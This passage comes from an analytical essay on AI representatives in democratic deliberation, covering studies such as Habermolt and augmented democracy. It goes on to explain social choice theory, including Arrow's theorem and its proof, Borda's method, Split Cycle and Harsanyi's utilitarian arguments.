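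Tessler and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, places this work within a trilemma that the political scientist James Fishkin described. Democratic processes are meant to combine equality, mass participation and good deliberation, but can usually achieve only two of them. A citizens' assembly, for example, picks its members fairly and gives them time to think, but leaves almost everybody out. An AI mediator can handle far more opinions than a human one, but participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round, so their attention limits how many can take part.

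An AI representative removes that limit by stating opinions, ranking options or bargaining on behalf of one particular person, who doesn't have to be present. Researchers also call such systems digital twins. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues proposed judging them by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would have if the person had taken part. This is a looser standard than getting every opinion right, since many errors don't change the outcome.

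### Habermolt, a public trial

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where AI representatives deliberate for their users. A representative first interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a free-text memory. The user can also ask for an interview on a particular topic before the representative takes part. At regular intervals, the representative looks through the open deliberations and joins one if it judges that its memory is sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It can also read everyone else's opinions and propose a statement for the whole group. Every representative then ranks all the proposed statements, and the site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons.

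By May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 representatives and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the comparison software finds no difference between two texts. Opinions that representatives wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from representatives that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity doesn't seem to be specific to one model.

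Opinions from longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others, with a correlation of 0.15 between profile length and similarity. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's default position on a topic replaces the user's view.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views. Diversity is also only a proxy for accuracy, because a representative could express distinctive views that the person doesn't hold.

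Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the deliberations. Two AI models scored each statement on representativeness (how often it expressed a participant's view better than a baseline statement did) and actionability (how close it came to a rule that an official could apply). The table shows five of the methods, with GPT-5.4 mini's score first and Claude Haiku 4.5's second.

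| Method | Representativeness (0 to 1) | Actionability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads all opinions and writes a statement (baseline) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| The same, with an instruction to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Representatives write and rank; Schulze method (Habermolt) | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings, with a statistical model in place of Schulze | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
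| One model writes 15 statements; representatives rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict. A statement that everybody recognises as their own has to stay close to what they already share, which makes it vague. If it names an actor or a deadline, some people no longer recognise it as theirs. In the nature example, "humanity should treat other planets with care" would win wide support but wouldn't help anyone choose between S, M and Z.

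But the size of the conflict depends heavily on which AI model is the judge. GPT rated the specific statements much less representative than the baseline, while Claude preferred them to the baseline 87 percent of the time and rated them only slightly below Habermolt's own. No humans judged the statements, and the AI judges used profiles and opinions written by other AI systems. The finding that Habermolt's method represents people best therefore shows only that it fits the AI representatives best.

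Habermolt lets users edit their representative's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and sends them a weekly email about an action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one. The data don't show whether the others were satisfied or had never looked.

The few corrections users made often toned down claims, changing "essential" to "supporting" or "always" to "generally". Other users added a second consideration that the representative had left out, and one complained of not understanding the text. The site's instructions may be partly to blame, because they tell each representative to open with a clear claim and forbid phrases such as "on the other hand". This is a serious flaw for deep democracy, because a system that makes every opinion sound firm loses the information it is meant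 to collect about how strongly people hold their views.

Fixing the memory also changes only what the representative says from then on. To correct past contributions, the user must find and edit each one by hand, which takes more work the more the representative has done. The site also doesn't record whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed their mind.

### Better at groups than at individuals

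*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests accuracy more directly. Augmented democracy is the idea that personal software agents could let people weigh in on single policies, rather than only choose between whole party programmes in elections. The data came from 267 volunteers who made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained language models on half of the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation.

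The best model predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent. The models mostly did better than assuming that people on the left want everything in Lula's programme and people on the right everything in Bolsonaro's. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, with 65 to 77 percent accuracy.

Predictions for the group improved much more. A sample of 5 percent, or about 13 people, poorly reflected which proposals the 267 liked most, with an *R*² of about 30 percent (100 percent would be a perfect match). Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining people raised the *R*² to about 75 percent. The predictions came from 2023 and 2024 models, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, so current models would probably do better.

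More information about each person should help as well. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe a teaching tool of the same name, for which an AI system interviewed 90 Americans by voice. From the transcripts, a model predicted their positions on a 30-dollar minimum wage and on hiring Americans first, with an average accuracy of 82 percent. But the interviews had covered both topics, and working out someone's position from a conversation about it is easier than predicting their view on a question that never came up, which a representative would have to do most of the time.

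A model by Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, helps explain why predictions can be good for groups and bad for individuals. The representative starts from a prior μ, its guess about people in general. If the person's true preference is θ, the representative's estimate is on average

λ × θ + (1 − λ) × μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The error is (1 − λ) times the distance between the person and the prior, so people with unusual values suffer the most.

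Suppose λ is one half for everybody in the nature example and the prior is the true average score for each option, which is 7.4 for S, 7 for M and 3.1 for Z.

| | People | True scores, S / M / Z | Representative's scores, S / M / Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal advocate | 1 | 0 / 9 / 10 | 3.7 / 8 / 6.55 |
| Nature supporters (each) | 49 | 10 / 9 / 0 | 8.7 / 8 / 1.55 |
| Nearly indifferent (each) | 50 | 5 / 5 / 6 | 6.2 / 6 / 4.55 |
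| Sum of all scores | 100 | 740 / 700 / 310 | 740 / 700 / 310 |
| First-choice votes | 100 | 49 / 0 / 51 | 99 / 1 / 0 |

The representatives misjudge every individual's scores, but the totals are exactly right because the pull towards the average raises some scores by as much as it lowers others. Adding up the scores therefore gives the same result as before. Under majority vote, Z goes from a narrow win to no votes at all. Even the advocate's representative votes for M, although she prefers Z.

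Addition is safe only because the prior here equals the true average. A language model's prior comes from its training. If that prior rated S at 6 and M at 9, the totals would become 670 and 800, and M would win even though nobody had changed their mind.

Unequal accuracy has a similar effect. Gudiño-Rosero found that all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than non-graduates. Suppose a huge population again prefers Z to S by 51 to 49, and representatives are right about 80 percent of S's supporters but only 73 percent of Z's. S would then win with 53 percent. Even in a large population, errors that differ between groups don't cancel out the way random errors do.

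Chen and colleagues also ask how much people would choose to reveal, since explaining oneself takes effort. In their model, two people who disagree tell their representatives more, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away. Two people who lean the same way each leave the effort to the other. As a pair, they never get closer to what they want than they would by taking part directly, although the time they save can make up for it. Someone whose preference is already close to the prior reveals nothing, because the gain wouldn't be worth the effort. The model leaves out how much people care, but those who barely mind the outcome would presumably make little effort either. In the nature example, that could mean fifty of the hundred people, so the language model would be guessing what half the electorate wants.

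### Predicting a view and having a say

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to AI representatives even if they accurately predict their users' preferences. One reason is that taking part in politics is good in itself, and people don't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to software. Another is that people change their minds when they deal with those who disagree, while a representative that works from an initial survey treats its user's preferences as fixed. Asking the user more questions would partly solve this, but Lazar and Manuali think it also matters that people meet their opponents and come to see the question from the other side.

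In the nature example, such a meeting could change which option wins. Each nature supporter gives M a 9. If a conversation with the advocate convinced them that M is as good as S, they would give it a 10, and M would win by addition, 749 points to 740. Representatives that faithfully report today's scores would not reach that outcome.

Lazar and Manuali's third worry is that people on the losing side might not be able to reasonably accept a decision that AI agents made for them. After an ordinary vote, the losers can see how the result came about, which gives them a reason to accept it. Still, Lazar and Manuali grant that politicians often represent voters badly and that AI might represent them more faithfully, and they call the experiment worth running.

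The best reply is to compare AI representatives with the representation people already have. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, make this case for mutual funds, whose managers vote at company meetings for millions of investors and know little about what those investors want. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy in a pilot, only 2 percent of those eligible took part. An AI representative takes nothing away from the other 98 percent, who weren't choosing a policy anyway. An AGI that acts on everyone's values would make far more decisions than anyone could keep track of, so most citizens would be in the same position as those investors.

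This reply is persuasive for the thousands of small decisions people would otherwise miss, but less so for the few they would gladly make themselves. This suggests letting people vote directly on large or irreversible questions, such as what to do with the planets, and using representatives for the rest. Even then, Fulay and colleagues accept that people who delegate may lose interest and eventually lose the ability to judge the issues.

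The losers' problem can be partly solved if representatives only supply the rankings or scores and a simple public rule combines them, because anyone can then repeat the count. But the advocate can check only whether her own representative reflected her views. To check the other ninety-nine, she would need to see their private profiles.

Fulay and colleagues also hope that representatives will eventually predict how an investor would vote if they had far more time and knowledge. That would replace present preferences with idealised ones and weaken the main safeguard, which is that one can test a prediction of what a person thinks now by asking them. If a representative predicts what the person would think after a month of study, their disagreement no longer shows that the prediction is wrong.

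### Interviewers that change the answers

An interview can also change the views it is supposed to record. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), an account of a workshop in Seoul, mentions a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people worldwide and could ask follow-up questions. Some workshop participants warned that such an interviewer has real power over the results, because it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to pass it on.

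An AI interviewer may also be very persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. These results don't show that interviews change people's minds, since an interviewer doesn't set out to persuade, but they do show what a slanted interviewer might be able to do, even if its developer didn't intend the slant. People with weak preferences are probably the easiest to persuade. In the nature example, the majority vote would reverse if two of the fifty nearly indifferent people switched from Z to S.

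Asking people to confirm a summary of their views can catch an interviewer that misquotes them, but not one that has persuaded them, because they will sincerely confirm their new view. A better check is to record people's views before the interview, as Ravi and colleagues did, and see whether they shift in one direction afterwards. Designers could also randomly assign people to different interviewers and compare the results. Using several AI models as the interviewers may not provide enough variety, given how similar the opinions from outside models were on Habermolt.

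Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, already uses AI interviews to make policy. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded it in 2025. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the party won a seat in the upper house that July and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7 percent of the vote. A citizen describes a problem to a chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the draft only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. If enough other citizens support the idea, it becomes an official proposal that the party's lawmakers may submit to parliament.

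This gives people more of a say than Habermolt does, because each citizen starts the process and approves what goes forward. It also handles far fewer decisions, and many of the resulting bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending HPV vaccination to men. Participants at the Seoul workshop agreed most widely with the statement that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they meet real political incentives. Team Mirai largely avoids those incentives by taking no position on divisive issues, putting them to a direct vote, and not acting without consensus. In the nature example, this caution would lead to Z, as Yudkowsky's did.

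## Combining rankings, and what Arrow's theorem rules out

Habermolt's representatives rank the proposed statements without saying how strongly their users feel, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Rankings are easier to collect than scores, and using them seems to avoid comparing one person's feelings with another's. But rankings that make sense for each person may not combine into a ranking that makes sense for the group, even with only three people.

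### Three people and a cycle

Ana wants wild planets, but would accept measures against animal suffering rather than have no wild planets. Ben cares most about the animals, so he likes M best and would rather have empty planets than unmanaged ones. Cora wants to leave other planets empty, but if people fill them, she thinks nobody should interfere with the result.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
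| Ana | S | M | Z |
| Ben | M | Z | S |
| Cora | Z | S | M |

Ana and Cora prefer S to M, Ana and Ben prefer M to Z, and Ben and Cora prefer Z to S. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and this example has none.

In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three outcomes, even if everyone votes sincerely. If the three vote on S and M first, and then on the winner and Z, Z wins. Starting with M and Z leads to S, and starting with S and Z leads to M.

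The hundred people in the nature example don't have this problem. Z beats both S and M by 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner, and S beats M by 49 to 1, with fifty people indifferent. Z also has by far the lowest total score.

### What Arrow proved

Condorcet's cycle is a failure of one method. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) recounts, Kenneth Arrow took a different approach while he was still a graduate student. He listed conditions that a method might have to meet and asked which methods meet them. His theorem, published in 1951, concerns a finite number of people and at least three options. In its modern form it has five conditions:

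- *Any rankings allowed.* The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *A complete and transitive result.* The collective ranking compares every pair of options, possibly as a tie. If it places *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, it places *x* at least as high as *z*.
- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
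- *Independence.* The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator.* There is nobody whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

No rule meets all five, so any rule that meets the first four has a dictator.

The independence condition is usually justified as a way to prevent spoilers. *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) illustrates this with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35 percent rank Kasich first, then Trump, then Rubio; and 25 percent rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump. Trump wins on first choices, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich would win instead. Independence forbids this change in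 the result, because every voter still ranks Kasich and Trump in the same order.

The word "dictator" can also mislead, because Arrow's definition requires only that the result always match one person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry imagines a conformist called Zelig who sits on a committee of three and always copies a neighbour. He is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator even though he controls nothing. But the word does fit in Arrow's theorem, which allows every combination of rankings, including those where the dictator disagrees with everybody else and still prevails.

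### The proof in four steps

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof short enough to follow in full. The proof starts with any rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that the rule must have a dictator.

1. *If everyone ranks Z either first or last, the collective ranking does too.* Suppose instead that it had S at least as high as Z, and Z at least as high as M. Let everyone who doesn't already prefer M to S move M above S. They can do this without moving anything past Z, because Z is at one end of every ranking. Nobody has changed their mind about Z and S or about Z and M, so by independence those collective comparisons stay the same, and S is still at least as high as M. But everyone now prefers M to S, so unanimity puts M higher. That is a contradiction. The argument also works with S and M swapped.

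2. *One person can move Z from the bottom to the top.* Start with everyone ranking Z last, so that unanimity puts it last collectively. Then let people move Z from last to first in their own rankings, one person at a time. When everyone has done so, Z must be first collectively. Somebody's move must therefore be the one that lifts Z off the bottom, and by step 1 it goes straight to the top. Call this person Petra.

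3. *Petra decides between S and M.* Suppose she ranks S first, Z second and M third. Everyone else keeps Z at the end where it was when she made her move, and ranks S and M in any way they like. Everyone compares S with Z as they did just before her move, when Z was last collectively, so S is above Z. Everyone compares Z with M as they did just after her move, when Z was first collectively, so Z is above M. By transitivity, S is above M. The others could rank S and M however they liked, so by independence S beats M whenever Petra prefers it. The same argument shows that M beats S whenever she prefers M.

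4. *Petra decides the other pairs too.* Repeat the first three steps with M in the role of Z, and they produce somebody who decides between S and Z. In step 2, Petra changed the collective ranking of S and Z while everybody else stood still. That would be impossible if another person decided that pair, so the person must be Petra. Repeating the steps with S in the role of Z shows that she decides between M and Z as well.

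The proof holds for any finite number of people, so it applies to eight billion as well as to three. It relies heavily on independence, which allows each step to apply a result about one set of rankings to another. Many proposals for escaping the theorem therefore start by relaxing that condition.

### An option that changes the winner without winning

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a method in 1781 that meets every condition except independence. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. If they rank two options equally, those options split the points.

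| | People | S | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal advocate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nature supporters (each) | 49 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearly indifferent (each) | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Borda total | 100 | 123 | 75 | 102 |

S wins. Suppose engineers then discover that M is impossible, so it comes off the list. With two options left, each person gives 1 point to the one they prefer, and Z beats S by 51 to 49, even though nobody has changed their mind about S and Z.

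Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition compares two sets of rankings of the same options, so M has to stay on the list. If everyone ranks M last instead, Z still wins, by 151 points to 149.

How ties are scored can also change the winner. If the nearly indifferent gave no points to the two options they rank equally last, S would drop to 98 points and lose to Z, which has 102.

### Letting the other options count

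Maskin thinks Borda's method is right to let M count, because where people place M is evidence of how strongly they feel. The nature supporters put M between S and Z, which suggests they see a large gap between the two.

His argument imagines an observer who knows nothing about the options in advance. If a person values the three options at 10, 7 and 0, the observer treats every assignment of these values to the options as equally likely. The gap between S and Z is 10 when the person ranks M between them, 7 when M is first, and 3 when M is last. So an observer who sees only rankings should still expect a larger gap between two options when another lies between them.

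Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified independence. It lets the collective ranking of two options depend on how each person ranks them and on how many other options that person places between them. He combines it with several conditions that nearly all voting rules meet:

- The rule handles every combination of strict rankings.
- It treats all people alike and all options alike.
- An option that rises in somebody's ranking doesn't fall in the collective one, and the rise breaks a tie in its favour.
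- If separate groups each arrive at the same collective ranking without ties, its top option is also the top option for all of them together.
- The result doesn't jump abruptly as the proportions of people with each ranking change smoothly.

Borda's method is the only rule that meets all of these conditions. Ana, Ben and Cora's rankings show part of the reason. Suppose a third of a large population shares each ranking. If a rule put S above M, it would also have to put M above Z and Z above S to treat all options alike, which would create a cycle. So it must rank all three equally. Ana's and Cora's groups both place S directly above M, so under modified independence only their combined share of the population matters when comparing the two. S and M tie when that share is two thirds, and S wins when it is larger. This matches Borda's method, in which each person in Ben's group gives M a 2-point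 lead over S and each person in the other two groups gives S a 1-point lead over M.

The same calculation involves an interpersonal comparison. Under Borda's method, one person who ranks M two places above S exactly cancels two people who rank S one place above M. Maskin acknowledges this. The comparison follows from imposing all his conditions together, although, as he notes, none of them mentions comparing people.

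His proof also assumes a continuous population, not a finite number of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by requiring that small changes in preferences not matter too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also derives Borda's method for finitely many voters when there are more than three options. With exactly three, as in the nature example, the case for Borda's method is weaker. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that meet a modified independence condition and other sensible conditions but are far from Borda's.

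Borda's method and adding the scores both pick S in the nature example, so Maskin's inference from rankings to strength of preference works there. But the inference can fail badly. In the last section's variant of the example, Z was worth 461 more points than S. If everyone's rankings stay the same in that variant, Borda's totals don't change, and S still wins.

A more practical problem is that anyone who can add options can create gaps. Suppose someone adds Z′, a copy of Z with one small defect, which everyone ranks directly below Z. With four options, a first place is worth 3 points. Z now gets 202 points and S gets 172, so adding Z′ has changed the winner from S to Z. Maskin argues that modified independence rules out spoilers, but he defines a spoiler as an option that some people rank first, and nobody ranks Z′ first. His assumption that the observer is ignorant is also a poor one here,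 because whoever wrote Z′ made it nearly identical to Z on purpose. If AI representatives can propose options as well as rank them, as they can on Habermolt, this would be easy to do on a large scale.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) weakens independence differently, which leads to a rule called Split Cycle. The rule finds every majority cycle and discards the narrowest majority in each. An option wins if no remaining majority prefers another option to it. Other options can therefore cancel a majority's preference between two options, but can't reverse it. For Ana, Ben and Cora, all three majorities are equally narrow, so the rule discards them all and the options tie. In the nature example, Z wins with or without M and Z′. Split Cycle protects the result from people who write misleading options, but it discards the evidence about how strongly people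 prefer an option, which Maskin wanted to keep.

### Preferences that line up

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every combination of rankings. If some combinations never occur, majority voting may be enough. The best-known case, which the economist Duncan Black found in 1948, is when preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. A majority then always prefers the middle person's favourite to any other option, and with an odd number of voters the head-to-head votes never form a cycle.

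Ana, Ben and Cora's preferences aren't single-peaked. If they were, the three options could be arranged on a line so that nobody ranked the middle one last, but each option is somebody's least favourite. This argument is quicker than checking every possible line, which Morreau (2025) suggests as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*.

The hundred people's preferences are nearly single-peaked. With the options in the order S, M, Z, the nature supporters like each option less from left to right, and the advocate likes each less from right to left. The nearly indifferent would fit too if they liked M even slightly more than S. The two people in the middle both want Z, so Z wins. Single-peaked preferences therefore make majority voting consistent without making it respond to how much people care. Other common rules can still violate independence when preferences are single-peaked. *Arrow's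 single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) finds that Borda's method satisfies independence only when the possible rankings are very limited, with few possible winners.

Discussion might bring preferences closer to being single-peaked, since people who disagree about the answer can still come to agree on what the question is about. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in 2013 with data from deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. Preferences did move closer to being single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, but people didn't generally agree more on the substance.

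This evidence is encouraging for questions with one main dimension, such as how much to spend on something. Questions about the future of other planets involve many dimensions, including wildness, suffering, cost and who lives there. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that with two or more dimensions, majority voting usually has no Condorcet winner, and a series of votes can lead from almost any policy to any other.

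Majority voting is even less promising for dividing resources. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora have twelve planets to share and each cares only about how many they get. Ana and Ben can outvote an equal split and take six each. Ben and Cora can outvote that with eight for Ben and four for Cora, and Ana and Cora can then outvote that and take six each. Whatever the division, two people can vote to take the third one's planets. John hopes that dividing up the future will protect unusual values, but majority voting could not produce a stable division.

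### Giving up a full ranking

An AI system only has to choose one future, not rank them all, so it may not need a complete and transitive ranking. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that all of Arrow's other conditions can be met together if this requirement is weakened slightly, so that strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be. The group can then rank S level with M and M level with Z while preferring S to Z.

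This has a serious drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard proved that every rule it allows is an oligarchy with vetoes. Some group gets its way whenever its members all agree, and each member can stop the collective ranking from going against their own preference. The group might be a small elite. If the rule treats everyone alike, the group has to be the whole population, so everyone has a veto.

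In the nature example, at least one person objects to each change, so all three options tie. Unless someone breaks the tie, nothing happens, which in practice means Z. If eight billion people each had a veto, almost every question would end this way.

A lottery can also settle a cycle. Maximal lotteries, for instance, set the odds so that no other option or lottery would beat the result by majority on average. For Ana, Ben and Cora, each option gets a one-in-three chance. That is fair to all three, but many people would hesitate to let chance decide the fate of other planets.

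### Putting up with occasional failures

Arrow's conditions have to hold for every possible set of rankings, so a rule fails even if it violates a condition in only one case in a billion. The theorem doesn't show how often violations occur in practice. If three people each pick one of the six strict rankings of three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6 percent (12 of 216 combinations). For a large population choosing the same way, the chance is about 8.8 percent, and it rises with the number of options.

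Real people don't choose at random. Adrian Van Deemen, in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014), gathered studies covering 265 real elections and found 25 with a cycle. That share may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write about elections that have cycles. Elections also have few candidates, who often fall along a left-right scale, so these figures are weak evidence about choices between thousands of possible futures.

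Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measure how badly a rule fails in a particular case. They remove each option in turn and count how many pairs of the remaining options change places. With *m* options, their stability score is

1 − (total number of swaps) / (*m* × (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2),

so that 1 means no changes and 0 means that every removal reverses the whole ranking of the rest. A second score measures agreement with majorities. It takes the pair of options where the smallest share of people, *a*, agrees with the collective ranking. If *a* is at least half, the score is 1, and otherwise it is *a*/(1 − *a*).

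In the nature example, removing M swaps S and Z under Borda's method, while removing S or Z leaves the order of the other two unchanged. That is one of three possible swaps, so the stability score is 0.67. Only 49 percent agree with ranking S above Z, so the agreement score is 0.49/0.51, or 0.96. Ranking the options by first choices alone gets a perfect 1 on both.

Sana and colleagues applied five voting rules to 1,070 Scottish local elections, and Borda's method most often scored highest. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, it scored 0.93 for stability and 1 for agreement, while counting first choices scored 0.80 and 0.44.

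The Scottish results are a good reason not to dismiss a rule just because it fails in a rare case. They are weaker evidence for using Borda's method in a deep democracy, because nobody in those elections was writing duplicate options to influence an AGI. The agreement score also rewards siding with majorities. In the nature example, Borda's method sides with 49 people who care a lot over 51 who mostly don't. John wants a rule to do this, but it lowers the method's agreement score. Sana and colleagues warn that stability and agreement with majorities can conflict with other aims, such as giving sizable minorities some representation.

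### Adding strength of preference isn't enough

All these methods work from rankings, while John's ideal also uses how strongly people feel. Arrow excluded this intensity because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Maskin adds that intensity is hard to check. Choices between lotteries come closest to testing it, but they also reflect how people feel about risk.

A system that collected everyone's scores instead of their rankings would still face Arrow's impossibility result unless it could also compare those scores between people. Amartya Sen showed this in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) by replacing rankings with cardinal values.

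A person's scores are like a temperature scale, in that the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary. If the scores are *u*, then *a* + *b* × *u* describes the same preferences for any number *a* and any positive number *b*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. If scores can't be compared between people, *a* and *b* can be different for each person, and the collective ranking must not depend on them.

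Someone who is nearly indifferent between S and Z might score them 5 and 6. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 50 turns these scores into 0 and 10, which look like those of a passionate opponent of S. The same kind of change can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. So if a rule can't compare scores between people, the only information it can use from a person's scores for two options is which one they prefer. Independence requires the rule to compare S and Z using only people's scores for those two, so it can use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

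If all fifty nearly indifferent people rescale their scores this way, the totals become 490 for S, 450 for M and 510 for Z. Z now wins instead of S, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Once there is a third option, cardinal scores contain more information than rankings. A nature supporter's score for M is nine tenths of the way from her score for Z to her score for S, whatever scale she uses. But using this information to compare S with Z lets M affect the result, which violates independence.

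That leaves two ways to use strength of preference. One is to accept interpersonal comparisons. Adding comparable scores then meets all five of Arrow's conditions, adapted to scores, and S still ranks above Z whether or not M is on the list. The other is to give up independence and measure strength of preference relative to a further outcome, as the Nash product does when it measures gains from a baseline.

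The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes grades as a way to escape Arrow's theorem. Under Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's majority judgment, for example, everyone grades each option and the option with the highest median grade wins. This method doesn't add scores, but it still compares people, because it treats a grade as meaning the same thing whoever gives it. If the scores in the nature example are grades, the median is 6 for Z and 5 for S. Half the people give M a 5 and half give it a 9, and majority judgment takes the lower of the two, so Z wins. Escaping the theorem doesn't ensure that strength of feeling affects the outcome in the way deep democracy intends.

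### Impossible or overblown?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem makes government by the will of the people an incoherent idea. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that there is "no logically coherent way to define the best interest of society" that is also fair, consistent and non-dictatorial, so it is a mistake to think of alignment as making AI serve humanity's best interests.

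This goes far beyond what Arrow proved. Adding comparable scores is a coherent, non-dictatorial way to define society's interest. People may object that the comparisons are arbitrary or that addition is unfair to minorities, but Arrow's theorem doesn't establish these moral objections. Sornette and colleagues also leave out that the theorem is about rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. A particular population may have no cycles, as in the example of the hundred people.

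Much of their evidence consists of real conflicts between groups, such as wars, colonialism and unequal gains from technology, but disagreement alone doesn't produce Arrow's result. When there are only two options, Arrow's conditions can all be met, however bitterly people disagree. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats people alike, treats options alike and responds positively to changes in preference.

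Any definition of collective welfare includes moral choices. Arrow called his own conditions value judgements and recognised that a rule need not always satisfy all of them. This is a reason for anyone specifying a deep democracy to state their moral choices openly.

Moorhouse's view that the reference to Arrow is "a bit overblown" is fair, because independence is the most doubtful of the conditions, cycles seem uncommon in ordinary elections, and deep democracy is meant to use more than rankings. But the theorem still applies in full to a system like Habermolt, where representatives submit only rankings. Sen's result also means that an AGI couldn't combine people's preferences neutrally just by measuring how much each person cares, because even precise measurements don't determine how much one person's preference should count against another's.

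No rule has all the properties one might want, but some are better than others. A dictatorship and Borda's method each meet four of Arrow's five conditions, yet hardly anybody would call them equally good. Which condition a rule fails, how often, and who can exploit the failure matter more than how many conditions it fails.

For a system that collects only rankings, the best method depends largely on who writes the options. If an independent body fixes the list before anyone knows how people will rank the options, Borda's method can make some use of strength of preference, and in the nature example it picks S. If anyone can add to the list, Split Cycle or Habermolt's Schulze method is safer, because people gain nothing by adding duplicates. In the nature example, both would pick Z, even if most of its supporters care very little.

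## Adding up strength of preference on a common scale

Adding people's scores meets all of Arrow's conditions if the scores are comparable, but so do other rules, such as picking the option whose lowest score is highest. In the nature example, that rule picks M, because nobody gives it less than 5, while S and Z each get a zero from somebody. Adding therefore needs its own justification. John Harsanyi gave the two best-known justifications in the 1950s, and both depend on measuring preferences with gambles.

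Suppose a nature supporter doesn't mind whether she gets M for certain or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of S and a 10 percent chance of Z. If S is 10 and Z is 0 on her scale, M must be 9, because a gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that people have such a scale if their choices between gambles meet a few conditions. They can compare any two gambles, and their preferences are transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which one they prefer. And no outcome is so terrible that they would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for something better. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.

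### Choosing without knowing who one will be

In his 1953 argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who must rank outcomes while having an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the argument's two main assumptions. The first is that one outcome is morally better than another exactly when this observer would prefer it. The second is that when she imagines being someone, she takes on that person's tastes and ranks outcomes as they would.

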